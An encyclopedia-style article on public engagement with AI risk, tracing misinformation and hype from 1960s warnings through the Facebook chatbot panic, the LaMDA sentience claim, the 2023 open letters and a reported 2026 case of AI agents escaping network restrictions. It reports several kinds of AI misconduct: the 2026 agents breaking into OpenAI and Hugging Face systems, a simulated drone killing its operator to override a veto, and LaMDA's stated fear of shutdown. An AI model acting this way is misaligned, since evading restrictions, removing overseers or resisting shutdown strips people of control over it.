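# Public engagement with AI risk, and the misinformation and hype that accompany it

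## What public engagement, misinformation and hype mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, recognising faces or planning. Hundreds of millions of people began to use it after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Specialists had already been arguing about its dangers for decades, mainly among themselves. By the autumn of 2026, newspapers covered the argument on their front pages, candidates in the US midterm elections took sides in it, and people with no connection to the industry talked about it at home. Public engagement with AI risk means what people outside the field read about these dangers, what they say to one another and what they do in response. A good deal of false and exaggerated material accompanies it.

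### What AI risk covers

AI risk is any harm that AI may cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote to help policymakers, sorts the risks of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and possible help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from chatbots inventing facts to systems escaping human control. Systemic risks come from widespread use, for instance when employers replace staff with AI or people stop checking its answers.

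Public debate mostly follows another division, between present harms and existential risk. Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as job losses, discrimination, fraud and pollution. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Many possible harms fall between the two. For example, an epidemic that someone engineered with AI's help could kill millions without wiping out humanity. The evidence is thinner for the more extreme harms. Researchers can count fraud victims, at least in principle, but for extinction they have to rely on laboratory studies, models and theory.

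Much of the argument about the most extreme AI risks concerns loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines this as the point at which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts by itself. The UN General Assembly established this panel of 40 experts in 2025. Loss of control would require three conditions at once: a system whose goals conflict with what its makers intended (misalignment), the ability to pursue those goals, and an environment that allows it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary ability.

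Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's summary of the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it did not consider that uncertainty reassuring.

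### Why informed people disagree about extinction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent. Yann LeCun, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's systems, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025) cites the pair in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart experts are. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that chance.

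Optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree mostly about how the technology will behave. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where optimists and pessimists clashed. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic clashes concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and only 11 per cent values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually, with countermeasures developing along the way, much as spam filters followed spam. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks a failure would leave no second chance.

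Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and speakers often don't state their values, although the method tries to recover unstated premises. But Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project with a very different design that also traced the disagreement to differing views about causes and forecasts. In that project, experts with opposing views worked together for months and ended with little agreement.

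The 111 researchers and engineers in Field's own survey fell into two clusters. One sees AI as a tool that people can switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried knew least about the concepts of AI safety research. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps people who already worry look them up. Only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came through one fellowship programme. The answers also divide less neatly than the two clusters suggest. Some respondents must have agreed both that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate such risks, because 77 per cent agreed with the first statement and 43 per cent with the second.

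### How the public takes part

Most people encounter AI risk through the news. Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) points out in *VET*, an analysis of how Americans talk about AI, that the large majority of adults have no access to formal teaching on the subject, so the press and social media shape what they know.

Some people also take action as voters and campaigners by signing letters, marching, writing to legislators or giving money. In the United States, some of the money goes to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates.

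People also talk to each other, usually without any plan but sometimes in a deliberative forum, where a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, study an issue, discuss it and report their views. One kind of engagement can grow without the others, as when a story reaches millions of readers without changing how they vote.

Anyone who wants to move the public, or measure it, has to choose a frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. One leaflet on chatbots opens with a child who came to harm and another with human extinction, though both ask for the same law. (Koçak and colleagues use "frame" for something deeper, the unspoken assumptions through which a person understands an issue.)

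Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue. Salience is how much weight they give the issue without being prompted. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, but when asked what will decide her vote, she talks about rent and hospitals and never mentions AI. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience for her is low. A poll that measures only concern can make an issue look more politically important than it is.

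### Misinformation, disinformation, hype and denial

Misinformation is a false or misleading factual claim, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) measures a claim against the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time, so in a fast-moving field a statement can be sound one year and misinformation the next. For example, the claim that AI agents had never broken into an outside company without step-by-step human direction was defensible in early 2026 but wrong after that summer.

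Disinformation is misinformation from someone who knows that it is false. Researchers disagree about how much intent should matter. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 specialists to define misinformation; 43 per cent chose "false and misleading information", and 30 per cent wanted to add that the spreader does so unintentionally. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017) defines disinformation as false information shared in order to cause harm. Under that definition, a campaigner who invents an AI disaster to alert people to a danger she believes is real is spreading misinformation, because she means no harm, but the National Academies would call her story disinformation because she knows it is false. Knowledge is the better test here, because sincere alarm and sincere enthusiasm are both common motives. But knowledge is hard to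 establish, and once strangers have passed a claim along, nobody can say what its first author knew. That is one reason the National Academies leave intent out of their basic definition of misinformation.

How much misinformation there seems to be also depends on how broadly the term is defined. A Pulitzer Center article cites a 2020 paper in *Science Advances* in which plainly fabricated news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet. The figure would be higher if the definition included misleading claims.

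Hype is a claim about AI's power, benefits or dangers that goes well beyond the evidence offered for it, and it need not contain a false sentence. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) shows how vocabulary alone can create hype. Engineers say that a model "reasons" when it produces intermediate text before its answer. A lay reader takes the word in its everyday sense and imagines that the model has a mind, and a company that meets objections can retreat to the technical sense. LaCroix and colleagues call this glosslighting. Their paper is a philosophical analysis of usage, however, and the National Academies would want evidence that readers come away with false beliefs before calling a true statement misleading.

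Denial means dismissing a documented AI capability or incident as invented or trivial. Doubting a prediction or asking to see the documentation is not denial.

### Five kinds of statement

False stories about AI took several forms in 2026, and the definitions do not fit all of them equally well.

Invented events are easy to classify. The claim "A hospital's AI changed the drug doses and killed twelve patients" is misinformation if this didn't happen, and disinformation if the person making the claim knows it didn't.

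Misinformation that misdescribes a real event is harder to spot than an invented story, because a reader who looks it up will find that something did happen. The claim "OpenAI's AI got out this summer and nobody can stop it" sounds credible because the Hugging Face break-in was real. But the activity did stop, so the statement as a whole is misinformation.

Fiction is not misinformation when it is presented as fiction. In the survey by Altay and colleagues, 77 per cent of the experts rejected the idea that satire and parody count as misinformation. A story becomes misinformation when someone passes it off as research. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity in order to make paperclips. A post that said "researchers ran a paperclip AI and it tried to kill them" would be false because nobody ran the experiment.

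Nobody can yet check the claim that "AI will probably kill everyone within twenty years." A claim is misinformation only if it conflicts with the weight of the evidence, and the evidence does not settle this one, so it is not misinformation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts find extinction plausible and others find it implausible. The opposite forecast, that this will never happen, is not misinformation either, for the same reason. The National Academies describe careless use of the word in the dispute over whether breast-cancer screening should start at 40 or at 50. Charges of misinformation have reached the medical journals, although the data support either age, depending on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

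A forecast that nobody can yet prove wrong can still be presented in a misleading way. "Scientists agree that AI will probably kill everyone" includes a false claim about scientists, which anyone can check. Quoting only Yampolskiy's 99 per cent, or only LeCun's zero, as the expert view hides the disagreement among experts. Leaving out the time scale also misleads. In 2023 many prominent scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Morris, some of them may have meant only that the risk was above zero, possibly over a very long period, while headlines suggested that the end might be near. A forecaster who claims certainty on the basis of a thought experiment is also engaging in hype.

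The last case is a true report that someone dismisses as marketing, as in "The Hugging Face hack never happened, OpenAI made it up to look powerful." This is denial, and it is also misinformation, because the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could draw on disclosures from both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The suspicion has some basis, since AI companies gain from looking powerful and a company's unsupported word deserves doubt. But a motive to publicise an event is not evidence that the event did not occur. "It was just sloppy security" is a more borderline claim. The panel named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it was more worried that training can give agents goals of their own. A speaker who knows of that finding and still dismisses the incident has moved from a fair point into denial.

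### The VET framework

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published a scheme in June 2026 for sorting what people say about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is. Effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks it works, both in accuracy and compared with humans. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects AI to advance technically, be adopted and affect society. Different positions on these dimensions give four narratives, which the table illustrates with made-up sentences.

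| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | "In five years AI will have cured cancer and nobody will need to work." |
| AI Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | "Superintelligence is nearly here and it will wipe us out." |
| AI Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | "Chatbots are glorified autocomplete, they will never be more, and they waste water." |
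| AI Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | "AI will change offices as electricity changed factories, over decades." |

The scheme shows that AI Hype and AI Doom, usually contrasted as optimism and pessimism, share a belief in strong, fast-moving technology and differ only in whether they see it as good or bad. This is why Morris thinks that Doom, too, may lead people to trust AI too much. Separating effectiveness from trajectory also clarifies her criticism of AI Normalcy, which is moderate about what AI can do now but, in her view, expects far too slow a pace of progress.

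Morris uses "AI Hype" and "AI Denial" differently from the ordinary words. AI Hype covers only positive exaggeration, and AI Denial is a whole outlook rather than the rejection of something on record. Adherents of AI Denial call AI both useless and dangerous. Both claims can be true, although Morris sees a conflict between them. A bad hiring program, for example, does harm because it is bad and an employer relies on it anyway. A complaint that such a program wrongly rejects qualified women would be close to AI Denial on valence and effectiveness, but it might be accurate.

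The scheme does not cover the evidence behind a claim, the speaker's honesty or, most importantly, whether the claim is true. Morris argues about accuracy separately, narrative by narrative, with examples from medicine, coding and mathematics. The claim "AI agents broke into Hugging Face" is true and "AI agents blacked out France" is false, but they could serve a Doom narrative equally well.

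## From specialist subject to newspaper story, before ChatGPT

Scientists began to warn that people might lose control of intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), argued in the journal *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to step in. He wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early draughts-playing program, published a rebuttal in the same journal a few months later. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

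Wiener was a well-known public figure, but newspapers hardly treated AI as a subject. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined the short summaries of New York Times articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, which mostly meant guided missiles in the 1950s and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. Concern about AI and jobs first appeared in an article in the early 1980s.

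A small research community formed around the dangers of advanced AI in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their readers were mostly other enthusiasts and a few academics. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, brought mainstream computer scientists together at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of their field. The New York Times reported on its front page that they were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. The panel's chairs wrote in their interim report that the group was sceptical overall about that prospect.

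### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, and that its makers might have only one chance to get the goal right. The book is a dense work of philosophy, but it became a bestseller. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, and in October he called AI "our biggest existential threat".

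In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak. Hawking argued that such a system would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. Neither Hawking nor Musk researched AI, but both were far more famous than the people who did.

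In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new American charity, published the first open letter on AI research priorities. Hawking and Musk signed it along with many leading AI researchers. The mildly worded letter describes the potential benefits of AI as huge, calls for more research on making systems robust and beneficial, and never mentions extinction. An attached paper lists research topics, from the effect on jobs to the control of very advanced systems. Many researchers probably signed the letter without sharing Hawking's fear. In the press, however, Hawking and Musk came to represent the whole subject. A 2015 New York Times article that Fast and Horvitz quote describes the problems with AI as those that lead "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry".

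### What researchers found in the coverage

Fast and Horvitz's main study covers the more than three million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. (Horvitz also convened the Asilomar panel.) They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism on separate five-point scales, and ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns they found in it, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

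The share of articles about AI fell from 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became more numerous after 2009. But the share of AI articles that raised concerns about losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also grew sharply, while complaints that AI was making too little progress had peaked in 1988.

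The direction of the trend is more reliable than its size. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. They also trained a program to detect loss of control in posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper. But Reddit users and Times journalists are not representative of the public.

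*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to their institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the figure for academics and six times the figure for government. Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

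Journalists often presented AI as a competent solution to public problems, from cancer to renewable energy, and rarely asked whether it was the best one. J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting as part of the background. A general reporter with an hour to spare can rewrite a press release but can't easily test its claims. Brennen and colleagues also found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination and privacy. But Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that research on other countries and on coverage after ChatGPT has given mixed results.

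A story from a company is not necessarily wrong. Both research teams measured the articles' tone, topics and sources, but neither checked whether the articles were true. The best evidence of how errors arose before ChatGPT is a handful of individual stories whose mistakes other journalists and the people involved later explained.

### The Facebook chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an experiment in negotiation. They collected 5,808 written negotiations between pairs of people who had to divide books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the objects were worth, and a pair who failed to agree scored nothing. The researchers trained a program to imitate these conversations. Then they let it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for good deals, a method called reinforcement learning.

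The reward depended only on the deal, not on the use of English. When both copies learned at the same time, their messages drifted away from human language, so Lewis and colleagues let only one copy learn and gave it a round of training on human conversations after every four rounds of practice. They mention the drift only in passing. One odd message read "i can i i everything else". Dhruv Batra, a member of the team, explained such lines as shorthand, in which a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five of an item.

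BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reconstructed what happened next. On 14 July the design site Co.Design ran an article asking whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand. It correctly reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots use plain English. The next day Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and by 25 July he and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were publicly trading insults about it.

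At the end of the month the website Inquisitr compared the bots with Skynet, the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian news outlets that ran the story took it from IANS. IANS also misdated the experiment, placing it a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

Outlets in several countries ran their own versions of the story. The technology site BGR used the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language", which Quartz quoted in a rebuttal. In Britain the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", as The Register reported in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). A tabloid quoted a robotics professor warning that similar technology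 "could be lethal" in military robots, according to Gizmodo. The readers' editor of The Hindu, who handles complaints about the newspaper, later recalled feeling a shiver on reading the agency's story in its pages on 1 August.

Mike Lewis, who led the research, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so when the bots in some experiments stopped using English as people do, the team ended those runs and changed the reward. Lewis said that, by the standard of the headlines, every AI researcher "shuts down AI" whenever they stop a job on a computer. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

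The story was partly true. The bots had developed a shorthand, and the researchers had stopped some runs. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably did involve shutting them down for a moment. The false claim, which made the story news, was that the researchers had acted out of fear. They had adjusted the experiment because it was giving them unhelpful results.

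The shorthand was not unusual either. In March of that year, researchers at OpenAI had described agents that invented simple codes. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) adds that agents which learn mainly by reinforcement might one day communicate in ways that people struggle to monitor. That is a reasonable concern about future systems, and the Facebook experiment could have helped explain it.

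Corrections did not fully undo the damage. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now carries a note that the researchers were not afraid of the results, but the claim that the robots were shut down remains in the headline. Some rebuttals also contained errors. Gizmodo's article, which was meant to calm readers, repeated Co.Design's mistaken description of the bots as a "generative adversarial network", a different technique.

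### The LaMDA story, 2022

The other famous distortion of the period began with the sincere belief of an insider, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group. In the autumn of 2021 he started talking to LaMDA, Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, as part of his job testing whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) told the story in the Washington Post on 11 June. During conversations about religion, Lemoine noticed that the chatbot brought up its rights and personhood. In one exchange it described a deep fear of being turned off, which it said would be "exactly like death".

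In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" ("sentient" means able to feel). Two senior colleagues looked into the claim and rejected it. Google then put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, after actions that included inviting a lawyer to represent LaMDA and speaking to a representative of a congressional committee. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to look after it, but nobody replied.

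Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) is a typical headline. It is accurate, unlike many of the headlines about Facebook, since an engineer did claim this, but it puts the startling part first. One man's opinion became world news although hardly anyone in the field shared it. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the claim "nonsense on stilts". A Google spokesman told Tiku that there was no evidence for the claim and "lots of evidence against it".

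The linguist Emily Bender explained to Tiku that such systems learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in vast amounts of text, and that people who read fluent sentences find it hard not to imagine a mind behind them. Even in the 1960s, a chatbot called ELIZA impressed users with imitation psychotherapy, although it followed only simple rules. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later named this tendency to imagine a mind the "ELIZA effect" (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026).

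Tiku also tried LaMDA herself. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. She then phrased her messages as he advised, and the conversation flowed. One short session proves little, but Lemoine's explanation undermines his own evidence. If LaMDA's answers follow the expectations of whoever is typing, its talk of fear and death reflects how it was questioned. His explanation also dismisses LaMDA's denial of personhood, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against his claim.

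Scientists have no agreed test for sentience, so nobody could strictly prove Lemoine wrong. His claim was still hype, because it went far beyond what his chat transcripts could support, but it wasn't disinformation, because he believed it. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and only then tried to support it with experiments.

There were also smaller confusions. Reports said that Lemoine had hired a lawyer for the chatbot. He replied that he had only introduced them and that LaMDA had hired the lawyer itself (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google dismissed him in July. The BBC's headline, "Google fires engineer who said AI tech has feelings" (*Blake Lemoine*, 2022), might lead a reader to conclude that he lost his job for his opinion. Google said it dismissed him for persistently breaking employment and data security rules, although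 it also called his claims "wholly unfounded".

Another of Lemoine's arguments got much less attention. He told Tiku that people have a right to shape technology that may greatly affect their lives, and that perhaps Google's staff should not be making all the choices. By the time Guterl (2022) interviewed him for *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine*, he was calling sentience essentially unknowable and something of a distraction. He complained that the story had gone very far from what he was originally trying to do, though he was partly to blame because he had led with sentience himself.

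### Lipton's "AI misinformation epidemic"

Months before the Facebook story, Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, had described the conditions for it. In March 2017 he published *The AI Misinformation Epidemic* on his blog, Approximately Correct. Lipton argued that many people in industry and among the public knew something important was happening in machine learning but had no concrete idea what. He wrote that this combination of interest and ignorance had created "a perfect storm", in which demand for stories about AI far exceeded the supply of people who could tell them properly, and impostors were filling the gap.

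Lipton's examples, as summarized by Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, included lists of "AI influencers" who had contributed nothing to the field, and journalism that had not improved as the subject became familiar. Educated people who heard what Lipton did for a living also kept asking him about the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence runs away from human control. The post drew more than 36,000 readers in three days, according to Lipton's *Notes on Response to "The AI Misinformation Epidemic"* (2017).

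Money made the problem worse. InfoQ's report of the same title (2017) presents Lipton's complaint alongside an investor's remark at a conference that any company with machine learning could see its valuation rise two- to fivefold. When The Register asked Lipton about the Facebook bots that August, he called them no more sentient than a bowl of noodles, but he also put some of the blame on corporate laboratories. He said they were promoting their breakthroughs in a way that most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming, and publishing articles that looked like journalism but had little of its scepticism. Facebook was advertising for an AI editor at the time.

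Researchers' own words could also mislead. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive", because they sometimes showed interest in an object worth nothing to them and later gave it up as a concession. The phrase describes the tactic well enough, but the experiment offered no evidence that the bots intended to mislead. Google had a similar difficulty in 2022. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two people who rejected Lemoine's claim, wrote in the Economist that same week that he increasingly felt he was "talking to something intelligent". In Tiku's summary, he argued that neural networks were striding toward consciousness.

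Lipton supported his metaphor of an "epidemic" with examples rather than a count, and he used "misinformation" loosely, to cover bad experts as well as false claims. No study from these years shows what share of AI coverage was wrong. But hype and error plainly came before mass participation, and in the best-documented cases they came from companies, their employees and professional newsrooms. Ordinary people mostly passed on what they had read. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) reports that in July 2021 social media users were still sharing pictures of sinister robots with the claim that Facebook had been forced to shut them down, four years after newspapers first reported it.

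## Open letters, summits and the first polls, 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Over the next few months, warnings that had mostly circulated among specialists reached senators, a prime minister and the White House press room.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 letter on research priorities, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in late March. The open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also asked for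 new regulators, legal liability for harm and a way to track large concentrations of computing power.

Unlike the 2015 letter, the 2023 letter made demands of companies and governments. One paragraph asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs and eventually replace humanity, and said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Blake Lemoine had made a similar argument the year before.

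On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Mila, the Quebec research institute Yoshua Bengio founded, announced that he had signed too (*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The total later passed 31,000. Anyone could sign through a web form, and pranksters added false names, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping. Yann LeCun had to explain that he hadn't signed.

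Reporters wanted people who could explain the letter. *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a page from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists four broadcast interviews with its researchers, three of them on the BBC. Some readers thought the letter called for a ban on AI. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that the pause would not cover all AI research or products already on the market. Researchers whose work the letter cites objected that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harms.

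No leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk had set up a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

### A question at the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for Time on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium and wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes his forecast that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

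The next day a reporter read those words to the president's press secretary. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, identifies him as Peter Doocy of Fox News. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre mentioned a set of principles from October 2022 and a "comprehensive process". Doocy then cited an expert who said that without an indefinite pause everyone would die, and asked whether she agreed "that does not sound good". People laughed. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre again referred to the comprehensive process and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's recent arrest of an American journalist.

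Doocy's summary left out two qualifications. Yudkowsky had written that death was the most likely outcome if someone built a superhuman AI. In Doocy's version, Yudkowsky's claim was that simply continuing to develop AI would certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky had encouraged that reading, though, by adding that he meant "the obvious thing that would happen" and not some remote chance.

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. In July seven companies made a voluntary promise to the administration that outsiders would test their models before release.

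### Hinton and the Senate

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google and was warning about AI. Hinton, then 75, had spent decades developing the neural networks on which today's systems run. He told the newspaper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He was harder for critics to dismiss as an outsider than Hawking or Musk. The same day, he wrote on Twitter that the article wrongly implied he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

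Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and software had read in a clone of his voice. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world".

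In July the subcommittee heard Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Senators of both parties said they did not want to repeat their failure to regulate social media. Congress passed no general law on AI safety in 2023 or 2024.

### The one-sentence statement

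The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter appeal on 30 May. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) gives its length as 22 words. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a longer preamble, which says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim in terms of the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can air in public without seeming absurd. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global*).

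Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names. The statement asks for no pause or particular law, so people who disagreed on most other questions could sign it, and company heads could sign it and keep building AI. Some critics called it marketing.

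The press release went further than the statement by describing the signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. The Center for AI Safety repeated the wording a week later in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, which it writes for readers without technical training. By the usual test the phrase was hype, because signatures are evidence of what experts fear and cannot establish how large the danger is.

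The British government reacted fastest. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei the week before, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

### The Air Force drone, June 2023

Two days after the extinction statement, newspapers reported what looked like a demonstration of the danger. In late May Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had warned against relying too much on AI at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike, which the operator sometimes refused. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied by US* quotes him as saying, "So what did it do? It killed the operator." In his account, the trainers then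 taught the drone not to kill the operator, so it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

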